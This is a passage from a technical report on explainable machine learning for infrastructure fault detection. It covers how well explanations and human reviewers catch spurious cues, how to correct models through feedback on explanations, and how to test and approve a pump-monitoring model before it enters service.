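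When the attribution matches the engineer's evidence, the explanation is plausible, but the model may have computed something else. In the X-ray experiments, Adebayo and colleagues compared attribution maps using a similarity index on which identical images score 1 and random ones close to 0. For the model that relied on the tag, maps from four attribution methods scored 0.65 to 0.81 against an ideal map that highlighted only the tag. For a model that did not rely on the tag, they still scored 0.46 to 0.61. The methods tended to highlight the tag whether or not the model used it, perhaps because it is a conspicuous shape.

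In that example a reviewer would reject a sound model. A reviewer could just as well accept an unsound one, because software that tends to highlight conspicuous things may highlight a crack in a picture when the model is reacting to the paint beside it.

A flawed model can also have reasonable explanations on most inputs. If the X-ray has no tag, the map can't highlight one. The researchers measured how closely the flawed model's maps for X-rays without tags resembled a normal model's. One explanation method scored 0.75, and the other three scored 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak similarity by the researchers' rule of thumb. They still concluded that the methods would not reveal an unknown cue. A reviewer usually has only one model, and an unusual map is hard to interpret without a sound model for comparison.

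The pump review would have the same problem if all 100 windows came from winter. Reviewers can only see a cue if the sample includes it, which is a good reason to spread the cases over seasons, stations and equipment. Even then, some cues may not be visible. When Adebayo and colleagues blurred the background of one group's X-rays instead of adding a tag, the maps' similarity to the ideal was only 0.13 to 0.21, even though the researchers knew what they were looking for.

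Disagreement doesn't prove a flaw either. The expert may be wrong, like the cable crews who believed that speeding up the vehicle raised the load. The model may also have found a valid signal that engineers don't use, such as a slight change in the timing between pressure and flow before a leak. Agarwal and colleagues point out that a model would not be an effective tool if it only copied a human analyst.

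An engineer can investigate an unfamiliar signal by asking whether it has a physical explanation and whether it predicts faults at another station or in another season. The developer can also retrain the model without that input and test it on data from elsewhere. If the results improve, the signal was probably local to the training data. If they get worse, the signal deserves a closer look before anyone removes it. Agarwal and colleagues ran a version of this experiment, training models with one measurement left out at a time.

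### Whether people notice a flawed model

Adebayo and colleagues also used the planted tag to test people, recruiting 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. The participants looked at the output of a model that identifies dog breeds and rated how likely they were to recommend it for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some saw a normal model and others saw one that relied on a planted cue. The researchers warned one group about possible cues but not the other.

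There were three kinds of explanation. SmoothGrad is an attribution method that highlights parts of the picture. TCAV measures how strongly the model's prediction depends on a concept that a person defined with example pictures, such as "floppy ears" or "tag". Influence ranking lists the training pictures that most affected the prediction. A control group saw only the model's predictions. The table gives the median ratings.

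| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Flawed model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Flawed model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Without a warning, no explanation led participants to reject the flawed model. Each explanation lowered its median rating from 4 to 3, but 3 is only the middle of the scale. Participants who saw influence rankings also gave the normal model a 3, so they had become more doubtful of both models. With a warning, only the TCAV group rated the flawed model below the middle. TCAV can test for a tag only if someone has already thought of the tag and collected pictures of it. The study does not report what share of participants correctly named the cue.

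*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanation methods may be effective for detecting unknown cues after all. Its evidence is a computed score rather than a test with reviewers, so it can indicate that an explanation contains a clue but not whether a reviewer would notice it.

Later experiments suggest that it is difficult to notice when a model relies on a misleading cue. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), an overview of research on explaining vision models, reports three experiments with 1,150 online participants. One used a well-known case of bias from earlier work, in which a model that had to tell wolves from huskies recognised wolves by the snow behind them. Participants studied examples, some with explanations, and then predicted a model's answers on the same task. Someone who understood the snow cue should predict that the model will call a husky on snow a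 wolf. Uninformative explanations made participants worse at predicting the answers than no explanation did.

*"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (Correll, Havens and Nourani, 2026) comes closest to giving a detection rate. The study's model used only race and gender to predict whether law graduates would pass the bar exam. It predicted that every Black man would fail and everyone else would pass. It was right for 93.7% of candidates, slightly less than the 94.8% for predicting that everyone passes. Each of the 83 participants judged eight candidates after being shown the model's prediction for each one.

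The researchers varied how much information each group saw. The first group saw where the model came from, the candidate's profile and the prediction. The second also saw accuracy figures. The third saw all of this, plus charts of the candidate's scores, and three similar candidates with their real results. All the information was true, but none of it showed how the model worked.

In the first group, 12 of 28 participants (43%) reported a problem involving race or gender. The share was lower in the two groups given more information. Only three of the 83 participants partly understood what drove the predictions, and nobody described it fully. The third group agreed with the model 83% of the time, compared with 70% for the others, and gave it higher trust ratings than the first group did. Most fairness ratings did not differ significantly between groups.

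The researchers deliberately left out feature-importance scores, which would have exposed the flaw, so the experiment doesn't test attributions. Participants saw something closer to what a small utility sees when it buys a finished product: the vendor's name, the size of the dataset, an accuracy figure and some similar past cases. The result suggests that this material can make a reviewer less critical even when none of it is false. The participants were members of the public recruited online, and maintenance engineers may do better when reviewing a system for pumps.

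In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used data that look more like sensor readings. They tested whether people could work out a simple rule from explanations of known accuracy, rather than whether they could find a planted flaw. Each of the 200 participants, all with at least a bachelor's degree, saw wandering lines with either a peak or a valley added. A simulated AI classified the lines by this feature, and a coloured band marked the part of the line that had decided the answer. For some groups, the researchers shifted the band so that it covered only 85%, 70% or 55% of that part. Participants practised on 20 lines with feedback, then predicted the AI's answer for 20 more, where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

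| Overlap of the band with the right region | Average share of correct predictions | Participants who named the right feature |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Even when the explanation was fully correct, only 27% of participants could say what the AI was looking for. Some in that group predicted very well and others hardly better than chance, which the averages don't show. The difference between 100% and 85% correctness was inconclusive, but at 70% and below nobody got more than three quarters of the predictions right.

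Part of the difficulty is that the band showed where to look but not what to look for. Similarly, an attribution may rank "motor current" first without indicating whether the current was too high, too low or changing too fast. The researchers chose a task in which nobody could rely on prior knowledge, whereas an engineer knows about motors. That knowledge should help the engineer guess what the model responded to, but the guess may reflect the engineer's reasoning rather than the model's.

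Participants' ratings of the explanations matched their success only in the group given fully correct explanations. A utility seldom knows whether its explanations are that accurate, so it shouldn't treat a reviewer's feeling of understanding the model as evidence that the reviewer does understand it.

The developer can instead test its own reviewers with a planted flaw. It trains a copy of the pump model on data in which the flow reading is slightly too high in every faulty window, and uses the replacement test to confirm that the copy relies on this error. Reviewers then receive explanations from either the copy or a sound model, without being told which. If seven of ten reviewers reject the flawed copy, the review would seem effective, unless six of another ten also reject the sound model. Ten reviewers per model is too few to estimate a precise rate, but may be enough to show that reviewers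 are missing the flaw entirely.

### How few papers test explanations on people

Experiments like these are uncommon. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025), Suh, Hurley and colleagues worked with a librarian to search Scopus, a large database of academic publications. They found 18,254 English-language papers with terms such as "explainable AI" or "interpretable machine learning" in the title or abstract, excluding reviews and workshop papers.

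A second search kept only papers that also used a phrase such as "human evaluation", "user feedback" or "end-user test", which left 253. Three reviewers checked whether each paper included any experiment with people. They set aside 16 papers as off topic. Of the other 237, 128 included an experiment with people, which is 54% of those papers but only 0.7% of the original 18,254.

The 0.7% figure is probably too low. The second search required the word "human" or "user" to come shortly before a word such as "test", "evaluation" or "interview". The list did not include "study" or "participants", so a paper whose abstract mentions only a "user study" would count as having no human test. The abstracts of the two 2026 experiments above use "user study" and "crowdsourced study", and neither appears to contain a phrase the search would match. Suh and colleagues also cite an earlier survey of 300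 papers from leading AI conferences, in which one in five had evaluated explanations with users.

Even if the count of papers with a human test were ten times too low, the true share would be only 7%. The exact share is uncertain, but most papers don't seem to test whether their explanations help anyone. The existing tests vary in quality. Of the 128 papers with a human test, 13 didn't report how many people took part, and some asked only whether participants found the method explainable.

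Research on infrastructure follows the same pattern. In *ASTRO*, Yar, Lail and Shah (2026) describe an attack detector for industrial plants as "easy to understand". The contributions they list are the detector, a method for setting its alarm threshold, and its detection scores on SWaT and WADI. A high detection score does not show that an operator would understand an alarm.

In *Explainable AI-Driven Cyber Risk Analytics and Model Reliability Assessment for Intelligent Governance* (2026, though the paper's own citation line is dated 2024), Haque, Rahman and colleagues claim that SHAP lets decision-makers audit a model's output and act on it "with informed confidence". Their study used a public dataset of network traffic and had no human subjects. They computed the SHAP explanations for an XGBoost model, but the main detection result in their abstract comes from a support vector machine.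 An auditor who read those explanations would learn nothing about why the support vector machine made its decisions.

### Interviews and prototypes from industrial plants

Three projects asked people who work in or near infrastructure what they want from machine-learning systems. For *Adopting AI to Protect Industrial Control Systems*, Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2025) interviewed 18 practitioners who protect the systems that run processes such as water treatment and power distribution. The practitioners often struggled with work after detection, especially diagnosing the cause of an alarm. They also described barriers to adopting AI, including limited data collection and low trust in vendors' technology. The researchers recommend pilot projects where practitioners can try a tool and see how it works.

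These interviews are good evidence that practitioners need help with diagnosis, but they do not establish that explanations provide it. Attributions performed poorly at the moment of the alarm in the same researchers' 2024 tests, so a practitioner who follows an attribution ranking could go to the wrong valve.

EXPLAIN was a European project that ran from 2022 to 2025, with 15 partners and eight use cases in process industries such as oil and gas, chemicals, paper and metals. Much of this work falls outside infrastructure, but the plants have sensors and control rooms similar to those in infrastructure. The project's guidebook, *Human-Centered Explainable AI for Process Industries*, includes a stage called "explanation review". After a model is trained, process experts check whether it has learned the right concepts and whether it has picked up misleading biases. The protocol above has the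 same purpose.

The guidebook advises developers to evaluate the model's performance separately from the accuracy of its explanations. It adds that designers see the model and the explanation software as separate, but operators often don't. An operator who sees a foolish explanation may therefore lose confidence in a detector that works well, or trust a poor one because its explanations sound sensible. A review form with separate questions about the flag and its explanation would help operators judge each on its own.

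The guidebook's key findings are lessons about design and do not include how many flawed models reviewers caught or how many errors a plant avoided. *An explainable, interactive approach to machine learning*, a profile of the project by ITEA, the programme that supported it, lists expected benefits such as greater acceptance of AI by experts and EUR 500 million in turnover by 2026. Neither would show that the models had become more reliable, since people can accept and buy unreliable models.

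At Idaho National Laboratory, Agarwal and colleagues built a prototype screen for their fouling detector and showed it to two people. The screen displayed the model's answer, its confidence and a ranking of the readings by importance. The participants went through six scenarios. The model reported a healthy system in three and fouling in the other three, with low, medium or high confidence. In each scenario, the participants chose between recommending maintenance and waiting for more information.

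The participants recommended waiting in 11 of the 12 decisions. In the other, one participant recommended acting when the model indicated fouling with high confidence. The researchers had expected action in four of the 12.

The participants' comments are more informative than the count. Both were surprised that the model used two of the motor temperatures, which they did not consider useful on their own for diagnosing fouling, and they became more sceptical when such temperatures ranked highly. One of the two is the seasonal temperature described above. The ranking therefore led both experts to question a specific input, as a review should, and the developers could test the suspicion by changing the data. Both also wanted to see how the readings had changed over time, and said they would trust the model more if it reasoned as they did.

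Idaho National Laboratory continued this work in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Technology for Predictive Maintenance* (Walker, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023). The laboratory's summary of the report recommends that AI tools for nuclear plants offer explanations and take account of the people who work with them. This is design advice, given without any measurement of its effect.

The 2022 study could not measure a gain in reliability, because the participants' choices had no confirmed right answers. Waiting may have been the better decision in some of the 11 cases. The researchers acknowledge this, and also that agreement with the model was a poor measure of trust in it. To test whether expert review improves its models, a plant would have to use past cases with confirmed causes. Some engineers would review models with explanations and others without, and the plant would count the real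 flaws each group found and the sound models each group rejected.

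## Correcting a model through feedback on its explanations

The pump model treats a warm motor as a sign of a fault because most breakdowns in its training data came in summer. The labels are correct, so relabelling would not help. Explanatory interactive learning trains the model on the engineer's objection to its explanation.

*A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) divides this loop, which Teso and Kersting introduced in 2019, into four steps. The developer selects some windows and computes an explanation for the model's answer to each. The engineer marks any evidence that should not have counted, such as the motor temperature. Software then turns the marks into a training signal and retrains the model. The developer tests the new version and, if it still relies on the cue, starts another round.

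Each round of feedback replaces the model that the engineer commented on, so the developer has to keep track of versions. *X-SYS* (Labarta, Hoang and colleagues, 2026), a design for explanation software, calls for records of which model, data and settings produced each explanation.

### The "right for the right reasons" objective

The best-known training signal comes from Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*. Training normally makes a model's prediction errors as small as possible. Their method adds a penalty for relying on marked inputs, so training minimises the sum of three terms:

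- prediction loss = −Σ y(n,k) log p(n,k), summed over all windows n and classes k
- explanation penalty = λ₁ Σ [A(n,d) g(n,d)]², summed over all windows n and inputs d
- regularisation = λ₂ Σ θ(i)², summed over all the model's weights i

The symbols have these meanings:

- y(n,k) is 1 if window n has label k, and 0 otherwise.
- p(n,k) is the probability that the model gives to class k for window n.
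- A(n,d) is 1 if the engineer marked input d as irrelevant in window n, and 0 otherwise.
- g(n,d) is the gradient of Σ log p(n,k), summed over the classes, with respect to input d. It measures how strongly a small change in that reading would affect the model's output.
- θ(i) is one of the weights, the numbers that the model learns. Regularisation keeps them small.
- λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the penalty and of the regularisation.

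Suppose a simple pump model computes a score s = 0.5 × vibration + 1.5 × temperature and a fault probability p = 1/(1 + e^−s). In one summer window with a real fault, both readings are 1, meaning one standard deviation above average, so s = 2 and p = 0.88. The model correctly predicts the fault, but three quarters of the score comes from temperature, which the engineer marks as irrelevant.

The prediction loss is −log 0.88, or about 0.13. With two classes, the gradient for temperature is its weight times (1 − 2p), here 1.5 × (1 − 1.76) = −1.14. Its square is about 1.3, so with λ₁ at 0.1 the penalty is also about 0.13. Training then moves each weight in the direction that reduces the total. The table shows one such step with a step size of 1 and λ₂ at 0.0001.

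| | Vibration weight | Temperature weight |
|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| After a step without the penalty | 0.62 | 1.62 |
| After a step with the penalty | 0.55 | 1.37 |

Ordinary training strengthens both weights because both readings pointed to the correct answer. With the penalty, the temperature weight falls while the vibration weight still rises, and the fault probability hardly changes. The vibration weight rises less than in ordinary training because a less certain prediction also reduces the penalty, since 1 − 2p is zero when p is 0.5.

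The developer can't choose λ₁ by its score on ordinary validation data, because those data contain the cue too. Ross and colleagues recommend increasing λ₁ until the prediction loss and the penalty are about the same size. In their tests, a tenfold error in λ₁ made little difference, but a far larger value reduced the model's accuracy to chance.

Because A(n,d) is set separately for each window, the engineer can mark temperature as irrelevant in a window where it is normal for the season and leave it unmarked in one where a failing bearing has heated the motor.

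### The founding experiments

Ross and colleagues added a grey square to one corner of each picture in a set of handwritten digits. In the training pictures, the square's shade depended on the digit. In the test pictures, the shade was random. A network that reached 96% on ordinary digits got only 55% on this test. After the researchers marked the squares in all training pictures as irrelevant, accuracy returned to the ordinary level.

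The researchers also joined measurements of iris flowers to unrelated measurements of breast tumours, so that either set could predict the label. Average accuracy was 92% with the flower measurements and 81% when they removed them from the test data. When the flower measurements were marked as irrelevant during training, the model was almost as accurate without them as with them.

In a third experiment, small coloured images followed two rules at once, and the network always learned the same one. The researchers had to mark about 1,000 images, 5% of the dataset, to make it learn the other. Fifty marked images were enough when every training batch included some of them.

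When no expert could provide marks, the researchers trained a series of models, penalising each for using the evidence that earlier ones had relied on most. An expert can then choose the model with the most sensible reasons. On the digits, the second model already ignored the grey squares, although some later models used them again.

### Other ways to correct the model

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, a 2024 survey, notes that many correction methods work only once someone knows the cue. The pump utility already suspects temperature, so it has four options.

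| Method | What the engineer provides | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty on explanations | Marks on readings that should not count | The model finds another seasonal reading |
| Counterexamples | A check that each altered window is realistic and correctly labelled | Impossible windows or wrong labels enter the training data |
| Removing the cue | One decision about a sensor | Useful evidence disappears with it |
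| Physical constraints | A rule that holds in all relevant operating states | A wrong rule affects every prediction |

A counterexample breaks the link between the cue and the label. The developer copies a healthy winter window, inserts summer motor temperatures and keeps the label "normal". At one minute each, an engineer would need more than eight hours to check 500 such windows. Deciding once to penalise the model's use of temperature in every window takes far less time, but marking windows one by one could take as long as checking the counterexamples.

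Friedrich and colleagues compared counterexamples with the gradient penalty on clothing pictures containing a planted square. On test pictures where the square no longer predicted the answer, the uncorrected model scored 58.3%. The penalty raised this to 89.4% and counterexamples to 87.7%, compared with 89.1% for a model trained without the square. However, counterexamples needed considerably more feedback. When the marks covered only part of the square, counterexamples improved accuracy by only 3 percentage points, because the altered pictures still contained the rest of the square, while the penalty improved it by 24 points.

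Deleting the temperature input is the quickest correction and prevents the model from using that sensor, but it also removes the temperature rise that signals a failing bearing. Ross and colleagues prefer to penalise the model's reliance on an input rather than delete it, because experts' marks may be imprecise. With a penalty, the model can still use the reading when other evidence is weak, so there is no guarantee that it will ignore the reading.

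A physical constraint could keep the useful part of the motor temperature reading. The developer might replace the reading with its difference from the temperature expected at the current load and outdoor temperature. An engineer would have to derive that relationship and check it for each type of motor. Another constraint could prevent higher vibration at the same load from ever lowering the fault score. Writing these rules takes more expertise than marking a reading, but the rules may still hold at the next station. Friedrich and colleagues compared six feedback methods but no physical constraints, so their results don't show which approach is better.

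### A metal press and an energy forecast

*Right on Time* (Kraus, Steinmann and colleagues, 2024) reports the closest industrial test. A force sensor recorded 2,264 strokes of a high-speed metal press, and the model had to tell normal strokes from defective ones. The researchers created the defects by changing the hardness of a spring, which made the parts tear. Press speed does not affect part quality, but it changes the friction and impact that the sensor records.

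In the training data, every normal stroke came from a slow run and every defective stroke from a fast one. The test data reversed this pairing, so a model that relied on speed would misclassify the strokes. An expert marked four stretches of the force curve that vary with speed, together covering about 27% of its length. These stretches occur at the same place in each stroke, so the same marks work for the whole dataset.

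Average accuracy across the two classes rose from 66% without marks to 78% with two stretches marked and 82% with all four. A model trained on normal and defective strokes at the same speeds reached 95%, but it was trained and tested on different runs, which may explain part of the gap. The marks may also have hidden real evidence, because they covered the start and end of the stage that forms the part.

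This method applies the penalty to integrated gradients instead of the plain gradient. It can also apply the penalty to frequencies, which helps when the cue is a constant hum with no particular start or end. Kraus and colleagues tested the method on one sensor at a time, whereas a pump model combines several.

They also tested forecasts on a public energy dataset. During training, they copied part of the answer into the model's input and simulated an expert who marked the copied values. On test data without this shortcut, one model's mean squared error fell from 1.19 to 0.60 with marks on 5% of the training samples, and to 0.52 with marks on all of them. The same model had an error of 0.26 when trained without the shortcut, so the penalty removed much, but not all, of the error the shortcut caused.

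### Results from 2025 and 2026

*Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) describes software that finds counterexamples by altering a picture until the model changes its answer. A teacher then judges whether the alteration changed anything relevant. If the model switches from "serious" to "smiling" when only a copyright tag changes, the teacher rejects the new answer, and the altered picture is added to the training data with its original label.

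The table compares this with RR-ClArC, a method derived from the gradient penalty, which acts on the model's internal representation of a cue. Each score is an average over four groups, one for each combination of class and presence or absence of the cue, so cases where the cue misleads count as much as cases where it helps. The first four datasets had 1,000 training images each, and the follicle dataset has 1,507 images in total.

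| Task and spurious cue | Uncorrected | RR-ClArC | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square; background | 51.1% | 78.6% | 94.5% |
| Smiling; copyright tag | 51.3% | 68.7% | 79.6% |
| Blond hair; sex | 72.7% | 74.5% | 79.1% |
| Cancer in tissue; hospital | 55.3% | 81.3% | 78.7% |
| Stage of ovarian follicles; size | 65.9% | 79.8% | 83.9% |

Counterexamples worked best on four of the five datasets, even though the researchers gave RR-ClArC perfect information about which images contained the cue. However, the teacher in most experiments was another model, trained on data without the artificial link between cue and label. A utility with such data could train its pump model directly on that data. A human teacher also improved the model, but only in a test on the simple squares. A teacher that answered at random lowered the model's accuracy to chance level.

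The results also depend heavily on the software that alters the pictures. On the cancer images, three alternative programs left accuracy between 48% and 55%, no better than before correction. A utility would need a program that produces equally convincing pump data.

In *Spatial Attention Supervision for Defect Localization* (2026), Rezvani Boroujeni, Saraf and colleagues marked relevant evidence instead. They used outlines of defects on 63 pictures of glass bottles, holding some back for evaluation in each run, and rewarded the model for responding inside the outlines. The model's internal activity matched the defects significantly better on the held-back pictures in four of eight settings, but its accuracy did not change significantly in any. The study did not test the model with a spurious cue removed, so it can't show whether the marks would help on bottles from another factory.

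None of these studies tested a deployed infrastructure system. The press experiment used real sensor data, but the defects were created deliberately, and the researchers planted the shortcut in the energy data.

### When the model finds another cue

In a sleep-classification test, Kraus and colleagues planted one cue at a particular time and another at a particular frequency. On data without either cue, the uncorrected model scored 10%. Marking only the time cue raised this to 24%, and marking only the frequency cue lowered it to 4%. Marking both raised it to 48%, compared with 62% for a model trained without the cues. *MiMu* (2025) cites earlier work that similarly found that reducing a model's reliance on one shortcut can increase its reliance on others.

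After retraining, the pump model could switch from relying on motor temperature to relying on the temperature of the incoming water. Inserting summer motor temperatures might then make it flag only 20 of 500 healthy winter windows, down from 210. But if inserting summer values for both temperatures makes it flag 190, the model has found another way to recognise the season. The developer should therefore change all the likely seasonal readings together, then measure recall on winter faults and at another station. A new expert review may also reveal cues that nobody listed. Friedrich and colleagues found one this way when they penalised a model's use of coloured patches in pictures of skin and its explanations then highlighted dark corners.

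### When only the explanation improves

A penalty on gradients has little effect where the model's output has levelled off. If the pump model's fault score jumps when the motor passes 40°C but stays level on either side, the penalty is small at 30°C and 50°C, even though temperature determines the score.

Friedrich and colleagues measured how much of each explanation fell on the square planted in the digit pictures. Penalising plain gradients reduced this share from 23% to 0% when the explanations were also plain gradients. With LIME, which the training had not used, the share fell only from 60% to 32%. But the corrected model was as accurate as one trained without the square, so some of that 32% may be an error in LIME. In the bottle study, explanations from Grad-CAM, another attribution method for images, improved significantly for only one of the four networks tested.

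A second explanation method can give reason for suspicion, but the replacement test is better evidence because it measures the model's answers. The developer should run this test in both directions, with temperature changes large enough to cross any threshold, and check whether the flags still change.

### When the expert is wrong

Suppose an engineer believes that brief dips in flow are sensor noise and marks them as irrelevant. If impeller jams often begin with such dips, the penalty teaches the model to ignore an early warning. Kraus and colleagues found only slight losses when up to 10% of the marks were random, but an engineer with a mistaken belief will mark the same valid evidence as irrelevant every time.

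To expose the mistake, the developer trains two models that differ only in whether they use the engineer's mark, and compares them on faults that technicians confirmed by opening the pump. These faults should come from several stations and seasons, so that a cue from the training data can't explain the result. If the model that uses the mark has lower recall, the engineer should reconsider the mark.

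Training a third model with the same number of random marks shows whether any improvement came from the engineer's knowledge. In the digit experiment, Friedrich and colleagues tested six methods, one of which gained 17.8 percentage points from arbitrary marks and 18.2 from correct ones. The confirmed faults have to stay out of the feedback loop, because an engineer who uses them to choose the next marks is fitting the model to the test. A utility with only a dozen separate breakdowns may have to wait for new ones to run this comparison reliably.

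## Approval before a model enters service

After the last round of training, the manager responsible for the pumping station decides whether the model may enter service. The manager must judge, from tests that other people ran, how the model will handle faults that haven't happened yet. Mistakes are usually cheaper to correct at this point than later. In *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment paper on AI in US infrastructure, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) point to the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet without foreseeing the cyber threats they have struggled with since. They want safeguards in place before AI becomes too embedded to fix or remove at a reasonable cost.

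### Test data that the developer has not used

The manager should first ask who labelled the test data. If the same technicians also labelled the training data, the model can score well by repeating their mistakes. A second team should therefore label the test windows from the repair evidence, without seeing the model's flags, and keep the labels from the developer. The developer should get only one attempt at the test, because each further attempt is a chance to adjust the model to the test, which makes the score a poorer guide to its performance on new faults.

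How the utility divides its data also matters. A random split would put some hours of a breakdown into training and others into the test, so the model would only have to recognise a breakdown from its training data. A split by time avoids this because the developer trains the model on windows up to a certain date and tests it on later ones. In a split by site, the developer trains the model on some stations and tests it on another.

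Suppose recall is 90% with a random split, 80% on later months and 60% at a station left out of training. The 80% figure is the best guide for a manager at one of the original stations, and the 60% figure for a manager at a new one. The later period should cover a full year if possible, because a test from April to September doesn't cover winter.

### What a test without misses can prove

Suppose a vendor offers a better model, and it catches every fault in the test. It may still miss some in service. If a model misses a share *p* of all faults, its chance of catching *n* independent faults in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on the miss rate is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

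(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

If all 200 faulty pump windows were independent and the utility tested the model on every one, a result with no misses would give an upper bound of 1.5% on the miss rate. The utility could use all 200 for testing only if the vendor trained the model on other data. A developer who needs half of the faults for training can hold back 100, which gives a bound of 3% if the model misses none. One miss among those 100 raises the bound to 4.7%, and two raise it to 6.2%. To show that a model misses fewer than 1% of faults, the utility would need to test it on about 300 independent faults without a miss.

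But the 200 windows may come from only a dozen breakdowns, in which case they are not independent. If the utility counts each breakdown once, a model that catches all 12 has an upper bound of 22% on its miss rate. If the utility holds back only six breakdowns for testing and the model catches them all, the bound is 39%. If the 10,000 hours of data came from one pump, they cover about 14 months, and collecting 300 breakdowns at the same rate would take more than 28 years.

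Counting the breakdowns a detector catches also requires a definition of "caught". If one flagged hour were enough, a detector that raised alarms at random in 5% of hours would catch a 48-hour breakdown about 91% of the time. The utility could instead require three consecutive flagged hours within the first 12. A random detector would seldom meet that requirement, and the crew would still have time to act.

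Wrong reference labels can make the upper bound too low. In the earlier example, technicians overlooked 10% of the real faults. At that rate, a test with 100 correctly labelled faults would also contain about 11 unlabelled ones. If those were the hardest to detect, and the model missed them all but found the other 100, its true miss rate on the test data would be about 10%, although the formula gives an upper bound of 3%. The formula accounts for chance in the choice of test cases, but not for faults that nobody recorded or for new kinds of fault.

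The bound also applies only to misses. A model that flagged every hour would never miss a fault, so the manager also needs the false-alarm rate from the same test, at an alarm threshold the developer set before the test.

The evidence a utility needs depends on what the model will replace, so it may not have to wait 28 years. A manager could reasonably approve a model with an upper bound of 22% if it only adds flags to the existing vibration alarms and inspection rounds. As long as staff keep up those rounds, a miss leaves the utility no worse off than before. The same evidence would be far too weak to justify cancelling the rounds.

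### Rare conditions

An average over all faults hides how the model performs in the conditions that worry engineers most. The test report should give separate results for start-up after a power cut, a failed flow meter, very high demand and a jammed impeller, with the number of cases for each. If the model caught three jams out of three, the 95% upper confidence bound on its miss rate for jams is still 63%. Listing conditions with no cases is also useful, because the manager can then see that approval for those conditions is based on a guess.

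Engineers can fill some gaps by staging faults on a spare pump, for example by disconnecting a sensor, partly closing a valve, or cutting the power and restarting the pump. These tests show whether the model reacts to the condition at all. However, engineers choose faults they can reverse, and a half-closed valve may look different in the data from a real blockage. The report should therefore list staged and natural faults separately.

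Where evidence is missing, the manager can limit the approval, for example to one make of pump within the tested range of loads. Sheh and Stanley's plan for NIST guidance gives a similar example, in which somebody watches a plant-monitoring system for changes in the environment "outside verified regions of validity". If the utility later runs the pumps at a higher load, the approval no longer applies and the engineers have to test again.

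### Whether to approve the explanations

The manager should decide on the explanations separately from the detector, using the replacement test and a comparison of the rankings with confirmed root causes. The comparison should use the ranking from the moment of the alarm, because that is what the operator will see.

In joint guidance from December 2025, CISA and partner agencies in the US, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK recommend that operators ask for AI outputs with clear documentation of how the system reached them, so that people can validate the results. They later write, however, that developers are the intended users of explanation tools, and that it is "an open question" whether the techniques are adequate for operational technology (OT).

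Fung and colleagues got poor results at the moment of the alarm, which supports the more cautious position. A manager who gets similar results can approve the detector but leave the explanations off the control-room screen and keep them for later investigations.

### Trials before the model can influence operations

CISA and its partners recommend testing in stages. The first tests use dedicated test equipment and a rough imitation of the plant, so developers can try changes quickly. Later tests use more realistic systems that are still separate from production, including real hardware connected to simulated processes. Simulated controllers can speed up this testing where the physical effects don't matter. CISA and its partners advise operators to move the system into production only after sufficient testing in these stages, and then to test it further there.

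A silent trial, often called shadow mode, is a cautious way to begin in production. The model reads live data from the pumps, and software stores its flags where the operators can't see them. An engineer later compares the flags with what happened. This exposes practical failures that a stored test set would miss, such as a clock that is an hour off or a sensor that reports in different units after a repair.

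During a silent trial, the operators shouldn't see the model's flags. If they did, they would look harder at the flagged pumps and find more faults there, while faults elsewhere went unrecorded, and the model would appear to miss fewer faults than it does. To look for misses, the utility can send a technician to inspect some pumps that the model didn't flag. It should also decide in advance what happens if a flag suggests immediate danger. For instance, the shift supervisor could receive that flag, with a note in the record that the case was no longer silent.

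A silent trial measures false alarms much better than misses. At the rates in the pump example, three months on one pump would record about 107 false alarms but only two or three breakdowns. The manager could then estimate how many wasted checks to expect, at least for that season, and judge whether the data feed is dependable, but would learn almost nothing more about missed faults. Running the trial at ten similar stations would record about 26 breakdowns in the same time.

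The manager should write down numerical pass marks before the trial begins. An invented assessment from CISA and its partners, for a system that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead, shows how easily this step can go wrong. It sets precise targets of 25% less downtime, 15% lower maintenance costs and a 10% improvement in overall equipment effectiveness. But it describes the required detection only as "reliable" and erroneous alarms only as "rare", and gives no figures for either. The only risk it lists is replacing equipment too early, although a missed failure could be much worse. The utility also can't measure a fall in downtime until staff act on the model's advice, so that target is little help in deciding whether staff should be allowed to act on it.

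For the pumps, the pass marks might be no more than 40 false alarms a month, usable data in at least 99% of hours, and detection of every breakdown that the existing alarms caught. The last is a weak test with only two or three breakdowns, but failing it would be a good reason to stop.

### Human decisions and fallback

Approval must also specify what the model may do without human permission. For systems that only advise, CISA and its partners suggest sending recommendations through the plant's existing process for approving changes. They are more wary of systems that act on equipment, because a problem can grow before operators notice it, and advise limiting such control unless a human is in the loop. Where AI rewrites control logic while the plant is running, they propose requiring a person to intervene when a safety threshold, a second sensor or a change in the plant's state triggers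 it. They say language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions for operational technology, because the models can invent plausible but false information.

The agencies also want operators to set thresholds for returning to a system without AI, such as a minimum level of performance or safety for the model's outputs. The plant needs a written procedure for bypassing or replacing the model, and its existing safety and incident plans have to cover the new ways the model can fail.

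For the pump, the fallback might be the old vibration alarm with a fixed limit. The software could switch to it when readings stop arriving for ten minutes or when the model flags far more hours than it did in the trial. These triggers catch a broken feed or a sudden change, but not a model that has begun to miss faults, because its output for a missed fault is the same as for a healthy pump. The manager should therefore have staff disable the model during the trial and run the station without it for a shift. The fallback cannot be relied on if nobody has maintained the old alarm.

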